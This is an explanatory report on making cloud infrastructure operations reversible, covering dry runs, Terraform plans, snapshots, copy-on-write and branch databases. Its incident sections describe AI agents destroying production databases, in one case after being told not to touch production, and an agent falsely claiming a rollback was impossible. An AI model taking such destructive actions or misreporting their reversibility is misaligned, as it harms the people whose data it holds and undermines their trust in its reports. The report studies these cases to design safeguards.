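# Making infrastructure operations reversible before acting

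## What makes an infrastructure operation irreversible

Most organisations that run a website or an app rent its infrastructure from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Infrastructure means the servers, disks, databases and network rules that keep the service running. To change it, a person or a program sends the provider a short message in a published format, called an application programming interface (API), and the provider's software makes the change. The live systems and data that users depend on are called production, as opposed to test copies. Most changes to production are easy to reverse. For example, an engineer who gives a server too little memory can give it more a minute later. Other operations are irreversible, meaning that once they have run, nobody can restore the earlier state with the means then available.

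Deleting a disk is the clearest example. AWS rents out disks as Elastic Block Store (EBS) volumes, and its API reference page *DeleteVolume* lists only one required field, the volume's identifier. A successful request returns little more than the word "true". The request is equally short whether the volume is empty or holds data that a business built up over six years and millions of writes. AWS does require the customer to detach the volume from its server first. The web console also requires the customer to type "delete" into a box, according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026), but a program that calls the API does not have to complete this step.

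More and more of these programs are operations agents, AI systems that change running infrastructure through commands or API calls. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab argues that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift, and that the agent often has no real sense of blast radius, the share of systems, users or data that a wrong operation can harm.

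### Restoration and compensation

In this invented example, a shop keeps all its orders in a database on one volume and takes about 200 new orders an hour. The owner asks an operations agent to cut the storage bill by removing unused volumes. At 15:00 on a Tuesday the agent mistakes the orders volume for an old test copy, detaches it and deletes it. The checkout page fails and the staff notice within minutes.

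Restoration means returning the affected state to exactly what it was, which the shop cannot do if no copy of its disk exists. The staff can still use the payment company's record of each charge and customers' confirmation e-mails to work out who paid how much, then ship the goods still owed. This is compensation, a further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent without restoring the exact earlier state. The term comes from database research. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed breaking a long database job into a sequence of short transactions, with "compensating transactions" to amend the job if it stopped partway.

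Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, put the difference in algebra. An action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

which means that performing *a* and then its inverse leaves the world as if neither had happened. A compensable action has no such inverse, only some follow-up that leaves the world acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays the fee. They keep "irreversible" for actions that nobody can even compensate at a bearable price. That is a narrower use of the word than the one above, under which the cancelled ticket is irreversible too, because the fee is gone.

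Exact restoration requires more than a backup. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts agents' actions into five reversibility classes, sets three requirements: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever is acting can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The third is easy to forget, but even a perfect copy of a shop's orders volume would not bring back customers who saw an error page and bought elsewhere.

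### The same command in different settings

The same command can be reversible on one account and irreversible on another, so a list of dangerous commands is not enough to identify irreversible operations. AWS's Recycle Bin keeps deleted resources for a period that the customer sets. According to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*, a deleted volume goes there only if it matches an existing retention rule; otherwise, the deletion is permanent. Timing can also matter, because a customer's first rule for a type of resource in a region may not take effect immediately, and deleting a resource soon after creating the rule may still destroy the data.

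Changes to the platform can also make an operation reversible. An older AWS support page, *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?*, said that customers could not restore a deleted volume and could only rebuild it from a snapshot, a saved record of the disk at one moment. At the time, Recycle Bin covered snapshots but not volumes. AWS extended it to volumes in November 2025, and since then the page's answer has been true only for customers without a matching Recycle Bin rule.

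On Railway, whether a customer could undo a volume deletion used to depend on whether it was made through the API or the web dashboard. In April 2026 a customer, antjanlaban (2026), described in *Postgress volume lost* a database that would not start because two volumes were set to use the same location. The customer deleted one of them through the API, and it was the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent. The same deletion from the dashboard would have waited 48 hours, and the customer would have been e-mailed a restoration link. Soon afterwards, after an AI agent had deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, Railway gave API deletions the same 48 hours, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered PocketOS's data. The provider could therefore reverse a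 deletion that the customer could not, so whether an operation meets the second requirement of Waghmare and Sufi depends on who is acting.

Whether an action is irreversible depends on its setting as well as the command. Zhai and colleagues assign each action a single class, but in their own example of an irreversible action, "deleted unique data without backup", the words "without backup" describe the setting.

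### What each preparation changes

When an operation's setting determines whether it can be reversed, someone can change that setting before the operation runs. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that waiting until afterward is often too late because the operation destroys the information needed to reverse it. For example, a database can't be reconstructed from the command that dropped it. In the paper's system, each tool therefore has a preparation step that runs just before the change and saves whatever the reversal will need, in this case a dump of the database's structure and rows. A few operations, such as sending external mail or making a payment, can't be reversed at all.

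The shop could have taken a snapshot at noon, its provider could have held every deletion for 48 hours, or the agent could have first rehearsed the deletion on a clone (a writable copy of the system) and then discarded the clone.

| Preparation | Chance of a wrong deletion | Data exposed | Undo cost if the deletion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No copy | As before | All orders | Rebuild what outside records allow; the rest is lost |
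| (b) Snapshot at noon | As before | All orders | Make a new volume from the snapshot; recover about 600 later orders from payment records |
| (c) 48-hour deletion delay | As before | All orders | Cancel the deletion and restart the shop; after 48 hours, as in (a) |
| (d) Rehearsal on a clone, then discarded | Lower | All orders | As in (a) |

Undo cost is the time, money, labour and lost data that reversing an operation takes. Both (b) and (c) reduce it sharply, though not equally. The noon snapshot lacks the 600 orders from the three hours before the deletion, so the shop still has to rely on compensation for those. A delay keeps the disk itself. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) gives as the main selling point that a recovered volume includes everything written since the last snapshot and runs at full speed immediately, without waiting for data to download.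 But a delay only helps if someone notices the deletion before it ends. The shop noticed within minutes because its checkout broke. If the agent had deleted a volume that only the accountant reads, once a year, the 48 hours would have passed without anyone noticing.

The rehearsal in (d) would have shown the agent, before it acted, that the shop needs this disk, because deleting the clone's volume would have made the cloned checkout fail. It would not prevent a later slip, such as pasting the wrong identifier into the real command. If the staff keep the clone, it also serves as a saved copy and the case becomes (b).

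A dry run reports what a command would do without changing anything. Like the rehearsal, it lowers the chance of error but doesn't make the command any easier to undo. How much it lowers that chance depends on what it reports. The dry-run option of AWS's volume deletion checks only whether the caller has permission. The shop's agent had permission, so the check would have passed for the wrong volume as well as the right one.

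The expected loss from a deletion is *p* × *C*, where *p* is the chance that the deletion is a mistake and *C* is what a mistake costs. A preview can lower *p* but never *C*. Suppose one deletion in 200 hits the wrong volume and losing the orders costs the shop $400,000, so the expected loss is $2,000 per deletion. A preview that catches nine mistakes in ten reduces that to $200, but a mistake it misses still costs $400,000 and may put the shop out of business. A snapshot doesn't change *p*, but if it cuts the cost of a mistake to $3,000, the expected loss falls to $15 and the shop can survive the worst case. These figures are invented, and a much better preview or a much worse snapshot could reverse the ranking.

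None of the four cases reduces the amount of data exposed, because deleting a volume deletes everything on it. The shop could reduce it by, for example, spreading its orders over several volumes or giving the agent narrower credentials. Railway issues access tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or a single project. A confused agent that has only a project token can't reach any other project.

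### Undo for operators

The idea of a general undo for people who run computer systems is much older than AI agents and goes back to two Berkeley researchers. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) noted that undo was familiar from every word processor but "virtually unheard of" in system administration, even though earlier studies had traced roughly 20 to 50 percent of outages to operators' mistakes. They built an undo system for an e-mail server that worked in three steps. Rewind restored all storage to an earlier snapshot. Repair let the operator make any changes needed to fix the problem. Replay then reran the users' logged actions on the repaired system, so that mail received since the snapshot was not lost.

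In case (b), the shop has no way to replay the afternoon's orders. If it had logged them somewhere other than the deleted disk, it could restore the noon snapshot and replay the 600 orders. For the mail server, the equivalent log took up about 0.45 gigabytes a day per 1,000 simulated users, which was affordable even in 2003.

Brown and Patterson also found that their system could not undo its effects on people outside it. If a repaired spam filter removes a message that a user has already read, rewinding the system cannot make the user forget it, so the system left an explanation and apology in the mailbox. Where they could, they delayed such effects instead. The server held back its final notice of failed delivery, typically for four hours, so that an operator who had misconfigured it could fix the mistake before any sender acted on the failure.

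In the experiments, rewinding a system with 10,000 mail accounts took 590 seconds on average. The storage device's own restore function took only 8 seconds, but it deleted every later snapshot, so an operator who rewound too far could not come forward again. The slower method allowed the rewind itself to be undone. The experiments measured only speed and storage. Whether real operators would make fewer or less serious mistakes with such a tool was left for later work.

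### The agent's memory and the world

An operations agent has two states to roll back, and they are easy to confuse. Zhai and colleagues describe the situation at time *t* as a pair (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ). The epistemic state, *E*, is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information. It is only data, so cutting the context back to an earlier point always restores it. The world state, *W*, consists of the changes that the agent's actions have made outside the agent, and whether those can be rolled back depends on the actions. Rewinding the shop's agent to 14:59 restores *E* and removes every trace of the deletion from the context, but the volume is still gone, and the agent will now plan as if it were there.

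Products that offer a "rewind" differ in what they restore. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rewinding files restores those that the agent changed with its editing tools and leaves the conversation unchanged. It does not undo the effects of shell commands, which an agent would use to delete a volume. The agent runtime that Eisenach, George and colleagues built in *L3M* (2026) can return an agent to any earlier turn and restore the files it recorded along the way, but "not what has already left the host". Restoring only the agent's memory can cause further damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how a restored agent can send a payment again because the rollback erased the only record of it. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offer any rollback mechanism.

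An agent can also be wrong about the state of the world when nothing has been rewound. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes two incidents from 2025. In one, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried it anyway and recovered his data. In the other, Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, assumed it had succeeded, and destroyed a user's files one by one by trying to move them into it. Vanlightly doubts that an agent so mistaken about what has happened should attempt the repair. Two anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but they show that an agent's claim about whether something is reversible is poor evidence either way.

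Advocates of safeguards such as previews, snapshots and delays disagree about whether an undo will work when it is needed, and about when an operations agent should have to prepare one. An undo may fail because a copy is incomplete or because other people have built on the changed state, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, warns of a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". Eisenach and colleagues let an agent act without asking if the runtime can reverse the action or has limited its reach in advance, and require a review of all other actions. But every copy, delay and review takes time or resources, even though most deletions are not mistakes.

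## The case for previewing changes: dry runs and infrastructure plans

Of all the preparations an operations agent can make, a preview takes the least effort. It changes nothing, so anyone can run it repeatedly or discard the result. It can also prevent harm that a saved copy cannot. Someone who sees the shop's orders database on a list of planned deletions can stop before the checkout fails, whereas restoring the orders from a snapshot leaves the checkout down until the staff finish.

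A preview also shows the scope of a mistake. It lets whoever runs a command compare what they expect it to affect with the tool's list. An engineer who expects to change five resources and sees a hundred can tell that something is wrong without knowing the cause. Skipping a check that takes so little effort is hard to defend when an operation has no undo, and a Google rule discussed later makes dry runs mandatory.

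An infrastructure plan contains far more than the permission check that AWS offers for deleting a volume.

### How Terraform computes a plan

HashiCorp's Terraform is the most widely used tool for "infrastructure as code". Engineers write files that describe the servers, networks and databases they want, and the tool calls the cloud provider's API to make the cloud match. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, cite a 62 percent market share for Terraform.

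Terraform works with three versions of the infrastructure. The configuration is the set of files that the engineers write. The state file is Terraform's own record of the resources it manages and their settings. The third version is whatever actually exists in the cloud, which has no central list, so Terraform has to look up each resource separately. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how the tool brings these together:

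1. Terraform looks up every resource in the state file and refreshes its record of that resource's settings.
2. It compares the configuration with the refreshed record.
3. It proposes the actions that would make the cloud match the configuration. The result is the plan, a computed list of what Terraform would create, change, replace or destroy.
4. If the user asks, it saves the plan to a file.
5. The separate command `terraform apply` carries out the actions.

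By default, `terraform apply` computes a new plan, prints it and waits for someone to type "yes". If it is given a saved plan, it performs only the listed actions but starts without asking for confirmation, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, so any review has to happen beforehand. Terraform can also convert a saved plan to JSON, which other programs can read. A replacement appears in the JSON as "delete" followed by "create", so a short script can reject any plan that deletes a database, even if nobody reads the plan.

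### A one-word edit that replaces a database

Suppose the shop has since moved its orders into a database that AWS runs for it, and that it manages this database with Terraform. An auditor asks for encrypted storage. The operations agent changes one word in the configuration, setting `storage_encrypted` from `false` to `true`. AWS can encrypt this kind of database only when creating it, so the (invented) plan looks like this:

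```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ id                = "db-orders-1" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (41 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means Terraform will destroy the resource and then create a replacement. A tilde marks each setting that will change, and "forces replacement" marks the edit that requires the replacement. "Known after apply" means AWS will assign the value only once the new database exists. The new database will be empty, although the last line, with one resource added and one destroyed, is easy to misread as no change overall.

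Britain's Ministry of Justice keeps a recovery procedure for teams that removed a single parameter from their Terraform configuration and ended up with an empty database. The procedure relies on a final snapshot that Terraform made during the apply.

The shop's plan doesn't show that the database holds six years of orders, because a plan lists resources and their settings, not the rows in a database. A plan in HashiCorp's tutorial ends with the same line as the shop's, "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy", but the resource it destroys is a randomly generated name, "more-swan". Someone has to know that the name is worthless and that the business depends on the database.

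### Guards against deletion

Engineers can put some of that knowledge into the configuration. If they add `prevent_destroy` to a resource, Terraform stops with an error whenever a plan would destroy that resource, including by replacement. With this setting on the orders database, the agent's edit would have produced an error, and the agent would have had to find another way to encrypt the data.

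The guard is part of the resource's own description, so an agent that removes the whole description also removes the guard, and Terraform will then plan to destroy the database. The guard also doesn't stop deletions that bypass Terraform. AWS's deletion protection covers both cases, because AWS refuses to delete the database until someone switches the protection off. An agent with broad enough credentials can switch it off, but that takes a separate, deliberate step that a careless command does not include.

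### Dry runs in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster, offers two kinds of dry run, one much more thorough than the other. The design document *KEP-576* (2018) describes both. In client mode, the command-line tool only prints the object it would send. In server mode, the tool sends the request, and the cluster processes it as usual but does not store the result. This processing includes validation, a check for conflicting edits, and admission controllers, which are programs that can reject or alter a request.

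The difference matters because many errors show up only on the server. When Kubernetes (2019) announced the beta of server mode, it gave the example of custom resource names, which only the server validates. A client-side dry run would accept a bad name that the cluster would refuse. For compatibility, the design kept the older, plain `--dry-run` option in client mode, so an agent that adds only that option to a command could get the weaker check.

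Even a server-side dry run could cause harm if an outside admission controller made real changes while checking the request. The design requires these controllers to declare that they support dry runs. If one does not, the cluster rejects the whole dry run instead of skipping that controller and returning a falsely reassuring result.

Kubernetes does much of its work after storing a request, but a dry run stops before storing it. The Knative project, which provides an add-on for running web services, warns users that a dry run does not start any programs or contact external systems. A dry run can therefore succeed even if the program would crash on starting. Similarly, when someone deletes a namespace (a named group of resources), a background process removes its contents afterwards, so a dry run shows the namespace but not the hundreds of resources that would disappear with it.

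Previews also need access to the infrastructure. One user wanted to check proposed changes without handing over the cluster's credentials, but Kubernetes maintainers explained that even client mode has to reach the cluster. Terraform's refresh likewise needs permission to read from the cloud. An organisation can still give an agent read-only credentials and leave the apply to someone else.

### How a preview can mislead

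A Terraform plan depends on the state file, because the refresh looks up only the resources listed there. If the file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration, even if all of it is already running. If an old copy of the file omits a database created last month, Terraform plans to create a second one. Users can also turn off the refresh to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect.

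Changes made outside Terraform cause a related problem called drift, in which the live infrastructure no longer matches the configuration. Yang and colleagues learned from interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers often have good reasons to bypass the tool. They may need to fix an outage immediately, try several performance settings, or turn on extra logging while they look for a bug. If an engineer enlarges the shop's server by hand during a sale, the next plan will include a change that shrinks it again, and the reader has to recognise that this would undo an emergency fix.

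Resources created outside Terraform don't appear in the plan, so a plan to remove an old network might look safe even though a server that an engineer added by hand still depends on it. Such gaps are common. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) cites a survey by the vendor Firefly in which only 6 percent of practitioners said that code covered all their infrastructure.

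Too much detail can also hide a dangerous change. *Demo* (2026), a paper on the drift-detection tool tfdrift, describes a test environment of 847 AWS resources with 62 deliberate changes. Routine automatic scaling accounted for 34 of them and only 8 affected security, but an ordinary plan flagged all 62 alike. Showing only the most severe changes cut the list to 17 but missed one of the 8 security changes. A reviewer who sees dozens of harmless lines every day may well stop reading closely, but a filter that shortens the list can also remove a change the reviewer needs to see.

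A plan can't show values that don't exist until it is applied. If the shop's new database gets a new address, the plan lists that address only as "known after apply" and doesn't show that the accounting program still has the old one in its settings.

Resources can also change between the plan and the apply, so HashiCorp tells teams that review an early plan to check the final one again. A saved plan fixes the list of actions, but the data in the resources can still change. Suppose a manager approves a plan on Monday to destroy an idle database, and a colleague starts storing invoices in it that evening. On Tuesday Terraform will still destroy the database, because new rows don't alter any setting that Terraform compares.

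Finally, the tools themselves can be wrong. Spielmann, Zakhour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metamorphic Testing for Infrastructure-as-Code Engines* that a faulty comparison inside Terraform or a similar tool could remove critical infrastructure while the deployment appears to succeed. Their experiments mostly found gaps in the tools' test suites, so the results give little reason to think such faults are common.

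An agent that reads its own plan may not notice when the output is wrong. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on diagnosing faults in a cloud system while one of its monitoring tools returned blank text. Its success rate fell from 50 to 40 percent at detecting incidents and from 22.2 to 11.1 percent at locating the cause. When a pair of agents had to confirm each finding with two different tools, average success with a faulty tool rose from 27.3 to 50 percent. The experiment used an open-weight model, gpt-oss:120b, and stronger models may do better. Still, a second check takes little work for any model. For example, before applying a plan that creates a database, an agent can query the provider directly to see which databases already exist.

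### How often plans fail

Planning catches many errors that simpler checks miss. *TerraProbe* (2026) examined 96 repairs by a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to Terraform code with security flaws. Terraform's basic validity check passed 87 of them, but only 38 produced a successful plan. A plan can also fail on a good repair if the right files or packages are missing. In the tfdrift test environment, 80 percent of the workspaces failed at first because their variable files were missing. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, found that only 59 percent of the reference answers in a Terraform benchmark completed a plan, partly because of missing packages.

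Nobody seems to have published a count of how many approved plans failed or surprised people in production. The closest measure comes from Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*. They studied rules that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, enforces but Terraform does not check in advance. For example, a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region. They inferred likely rules from public code and confirmed 510 of them by deploying, for each rule, one program that obeyed it and a similar one that broke it. Of about 4,200 public projects for which Terraform could produce a plan, 85 (2 percent) broke at least one confirmed rule.

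That 2 percent is a share of projects, not of applies. It is probably too low for new edits, because owners of public projects have often already deployed their code and fixed what failed, and because the 510 rules cover only part of Azure. It also excludes the worst surprises, in which the apply does exactly what the plan listed but the plan was a mistake.

In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, about 75 percent of failures came when Azure rejected the initial request to create a resource. By then, Terraform may already have carried out other parts of the plan. This is especially dangerous when Terraform is replacing a resource, because it normally destroys the old one before creating the new one. If AWS then rejected the request to create the shop's encrypted database, the shop would have no orders database.

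### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code ran a Terraform command that deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community offering free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published his account under the name alexeyondata, as *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. In March, Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake alone would not have deleted the database.

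Grigorev wanted to host a second website on AWS. Claude Code advised him to give the site a separate Terraform setup, but he added it to the existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of his existing infrastructure and planned to create about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six. The number alarmed him, but he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, and it had already begun to apply the plan. He stopped it after it had created some duplicates.

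Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and not to touch production. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder, so the state file there now listed the real production system. The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time, so it proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev saw this and let it go ahead because he thought the file still listed only the duplicates. The command deleted the production network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

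The command destroyed production because the state file was complete by then. With the almost empty state file from earlier that evening, it would have removed only the duplicates. A plan made from the complete file would have been accurate and would have listed the course database among the resources to destroy. By default, `terraform destroy` prints this list with the warning "There is no undo" and waits for a "yes". Grigorev's timeline describes the command as "auto-approve", an option that skips the wait, so the agent had no chance to read the list before the deletions began.

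Grigorev had to read the plan himself. He ran the site alone and knew which database held the students' work. He probably would have understood the list, since he saw at once that something was wrong when the evening's first plan listed a hundred resources. But both times, there was no pause between the plan and the apply. A script that rejected any plan to delete a database would also have stopped the command, as would `prevent_destroy`. His case therefore supports requiring a preview only if the apply has to wait for a person or program to check it.

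Grigorev had counted on nightly backups, but they had disappeared along with the database. He upgraded to an AWS support plan that added about 10 percent to his bill. While he waited, he worked on how to run the current course without its data, and he expected to lose the records of older courses for good. AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. As in the PocketOS case, only the provider could reverse the deletion.

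He has since moved the state file to shared storage and turned on `prevent_destroy` and AWS's deletion protection. Immediately after the recovery, he stopped letting the agent run Terraform. It could generate a plan, but he read the plan and ran the commands himself. He now also keeps copies of the database outside Terraform's control, because reading a plan carefully can't bring back a database that is already gone.

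## The case for saving state first: snapshots, copy-on-write clones and branches

The main argument for saving state before every destructive change is that a saved copy helps even with mistakes that nobody foresaw, while a preview prevents only those that someone recognises in it. A snapshot helps whether an engineer misreads a plan, a tool has a bug, or an agent is certain that a production disk is a test copy.

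Saving state first also limits the worst case, which advocates argue matters more than the average. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, point out that the benefits of automation build up slowly over many successes, whereas a deleted database is a sudden loss. People deciding whether to trust an agent therefore look at the worst thing it could do, and making it right slightly more often does little to reassure them.

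*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports an overhead of 14.5 percent, about 1.8 seconds per operation, for a system that can roll back changes to an agent's local files. The paper compares this delay with losing a production database, which would be far worse, but the system could not undo most such losses. Most production databases run at a cloud provider, where reversing a change takes a further API call.

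### A planning command that emptied a database

In July 2026 an agent emptied a production database with a command that engineers use for planning. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the start of the developer's Reddit post, in which the developer had heard a lot about Claude Code, decided to try it, and lost the entire database within ten minutes. Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

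The developer was reworking a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase. The agent was free to run commands and repair the schema, which is the structure of the tables. It used Prisma, a tool that changes schemas through a series of files called migrations. The command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of a schema. To work out what the migrations would produce, Prisma can replay them in a disposable "shadow database", which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address for the shadow database.

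Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated set of migrations. The site lost its users, reviews and likes, along with nearly 130 entries about software tools. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer what it had done. Backups restored only part of the data. The developer recovered more from other sources, but still had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database.

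In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames the tools more than the agents. Madden writes for Prisma and was promoting its new version, which has no shadow database, but is frank about the old design. Prisma wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, and the only safeguard against entering the production address as the shadow database's address was a warning in the documentation.

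A rule requiring a snapshot before every destructive command might not have saved this database, because the agent thought it was only making a comparison. The rule would have to cover every command run with write access to production. Alternatively, the provider could take snapshots on a schedule, regardless of what the agent believes it is doing, although restoring one loses any changes made after it was taken.

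### How copy-on-write works

Frequent snapshots are practical only if each one takes little time and storage. A full copy of a 1,000 GB disk needs another 1,000 GB of space and, at 200 MB a second, takes more than an hour. Copy-on-write avoids most of this by sharing unchanged data between two versions and storing only later changes separately.

A disk stores data in numbered blocks of fixed size. Suppose a disk has four blocks containing A, B, C and D, and the shop takes a snapshot at noon. In the afternoon, its database overwrites the second block twice.

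| Moment | Live disk | Snapshot's own storage |
|---|---|---|
| Noon, snapshot taken | A, B, C, D | Empty |
| First write to block 2 | A, B1, C, D | B |
| Second write to block 2 | A, B2, C, D | B |

At noon the system starts tracking changes but copies no data. When the first write arrives, the system reads the old B, copies it to the snapshot's storage and then writes B1 to the live disk. As Zadara's *Storage Snapshot* explains, this turns one write into a read and two writes, but only once per block for each snapshot. The second write needs no copying because the snapshot already has B. To restore the noon version, the system takes B from the snapshot's storage and A, C and D from the live disk.

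If the shop takes a snapshot of a 1,000 GB volume and later overwrites 20 GB of it, the snapshot needs about 20 GB of extra storage, plus a small index. Overwriting the same 20 GB ten more times takes no more storage. According to *Device-mapper snapshot support*, in the Linux kernel documentation, the Linux version also copies only the chunks of data that change and puts them on a separate device.

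The 20 GB counts whole blocks, which can add up to much more than the data that changed. Updating a million 100-byte rows writes only 100 MB of new data, but if each row is in a different 64 KB block, the snapshot has to keep 64 GB. A schema change that rewrites every row can make the snapshot nearly as large as the original, so snapshots save the least storage over a full copy when a migration is large.

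Redirect-on-write leaves the old block in place and writes the new data somewhere else. In the example, B would stay where it is, B1 would go to an empty block, and the live disk's index would point there. This avoids the extra read and write, and ITWissen's *redirect on write (snapshot) (RoW)* rates it as faster and better suited to long-term snapshots. But the live data gradually scatters across the disk. Dell's *Copy or redirect on write* describes a storage system that switches between the two methods, mostly using copy-on-write because it keeps live files less fragmented. In the shop's case, both methods store about 20 GB.

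### Snapshots taken mid-write

A snapshot records what is on the disk, but a running database also has recent changes in memory. Suppose a customer buys the last blue mug, and the system takes a snapshot after the database has written the order to disk but before it has written the new stock count. The snapshot contains the order but still lists one mug for sale.

A crash-consistent snapshot captures a disk as it would look after a power cut. Most databases can recover from one because they record each change in a log before making it, and on restarting they use the log to finish or discard incomplete changes. Recovery can fail if the log and the data are on separate volumes and the snapshots come from slightly different moments. A program that writes ordinary files without a log may leave a half-written file in the snapshot.

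For an application-consistent snapshot, the application finishes its current work, flushes its data from memory to disk and briefly holds new writes while the system takes the snapshot. The restored copy then needs no repair, but someone has to arrange the pause, which an agent that has only the disk's identifier can't do.

The storage system may also need to be paused. The Linux kernel documentation warns that attaching a snapshot to a device without suspending the device could corrupt data. Version 18 of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system, can clone a database almost instantly by sharing its disk blocks, but every connection to the original must be closed first, so the shop would have to disconnect its checkout each time.

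### Where the snapshot is kept

A copy-on-write snapshot depends on the live disk for any blocks it doesn't store itself. In the four-block example, the snapshot's own storage contains only B, so if the live disk fails, A, C and D are lost and the snapshot is useless. Blocks and Files' *Snapshot* therefore advises copying a snapshot to another device if it has to survive a hardware failure. That copy takes up the full 1,000 GB, at least the first time.

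Keeping a backup on a second device doesn't help if the same command deletes both copies. At PocketOS, a single API call deleted the volume-level backups along with the production database, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. DataTalks.Club also lost its nightly backups along with its database.

Even when the provider keeps snapshots after a volume is deleted, an agent with permission to delete snapshots can remove them with a second command. An agent told to cut the storage bill might well do so, since old snapshots look like waste. It is safer to let the agent create snapshots but not delete them, and to keep at least one copy in an account it can't reach.

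### Branches: trying the change on a clone

A branch is a writable clone that an agent can change in isolation and then merge or discard, whereas a snapshot only preserves a past state. Like a snapshot, a copy-on-write branch takes little extra storage to create, because it shares all its unchanged data with the original. The shop's agent could delete 10,000 old orders on a branch and check that the accounts still add up before anyone changes production.

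Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built a file system called BranchFS for agents that try several solutions at once. It works in three stages:

1. The agent creates one or more branches, and the original becomes read-only.
2. Each branch records its own changes. The first time an agent edits a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the branch. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS leaves a tombstone, a marker that hides the original from that branch.
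3. The agent either commits a branch, which applies its deletions and changed files to the original, or aborts it, which throws the changes away. The first commit wins, and BranchFS invalidates the other branches because they started from a version that is now out of date.

Creating a branch took 292 microseconds (millionths of a second) with 100 files in the original, 317 with 1,000 and 310 with 10,000. The time hardly varies because BranchFS only creates an empty folder for future changes. The cost of a commit depends on how much the agent changed:

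| Data changed | Commit (microseconds) | Abort (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 317 | 315 |
| 100 KB | 514 | 365 |
| 1 MB | 2,100 | 890 |

These figures are medians of ten trials on one small computer, and the largest change was only 1 MB. BranchFS read a large file at 19 percent of normal speed, or 82 percent with a shortcut for unmodified files. Neither slowdown matters much to an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond.

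BranchFS suits source code and configuration better than databases. A database may keep millions of rows in one large file, and changing one row would copy the whole file. A branch can also contain links to fixed locations outside it, and an agent that follows one reaches the original file, not a copy. The prototype covers only files. Wang and Zheng designed a Linux system call, `branch()`, to isolate running programs as well, but had not built it when they published.

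Making the original read-only avoids conflicts between the branch and newer changes, but a shop can't stop taking orders while its agent experiments. If the agent spends ten minutes on a branch, production will have taken about 33 new orders, and replacing production with the branch would lose them. Either the system has to merge the two versions, or the agent has to repeat the tested change on production. Prisma plans a service that takes the second approach. According to Madden, it will try a migration on a duplicate of the production database and, when someone asks for the real change, take a backup immediately before making it. Neither the developer nor the agent will need credentials that can modify production.

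### How databases cope with many branches

Several companies now sell databases with built-in branching. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, tested whether these products could support agents that create branches constantly. In each step of the benchmark, an agent creates a branch, changes it, runs queries to judge the result and sometimes deletes it. The five workloads combine these steps in different ways:

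- In software development, five agents alter tables and run tests.
- In failure reproduction, an agent replays old transactions on fresh branches to find the one that caused an error.
- In data curation, agents try different repairs to faulty records.
- In tree search, agents explore long sequences of decisions and extend the most promising ones.
- In simulation, 1,000 branches each play out a different possible future.

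The databases use copy-on-write at different levels. Xata and TigerData share disk blocks underneath the database, much as in the four-block example. Neon keeps a log of every change and starts a branch by marking a position in it, so both versions share everything before that point. Dolt arranges the data in a tree, and a new branch is just a pointer to the tree's root. Ang and colleagues also tested ordinary PostgreSQL, using its new clone feature and, separately, transactions that an agent can roll back.

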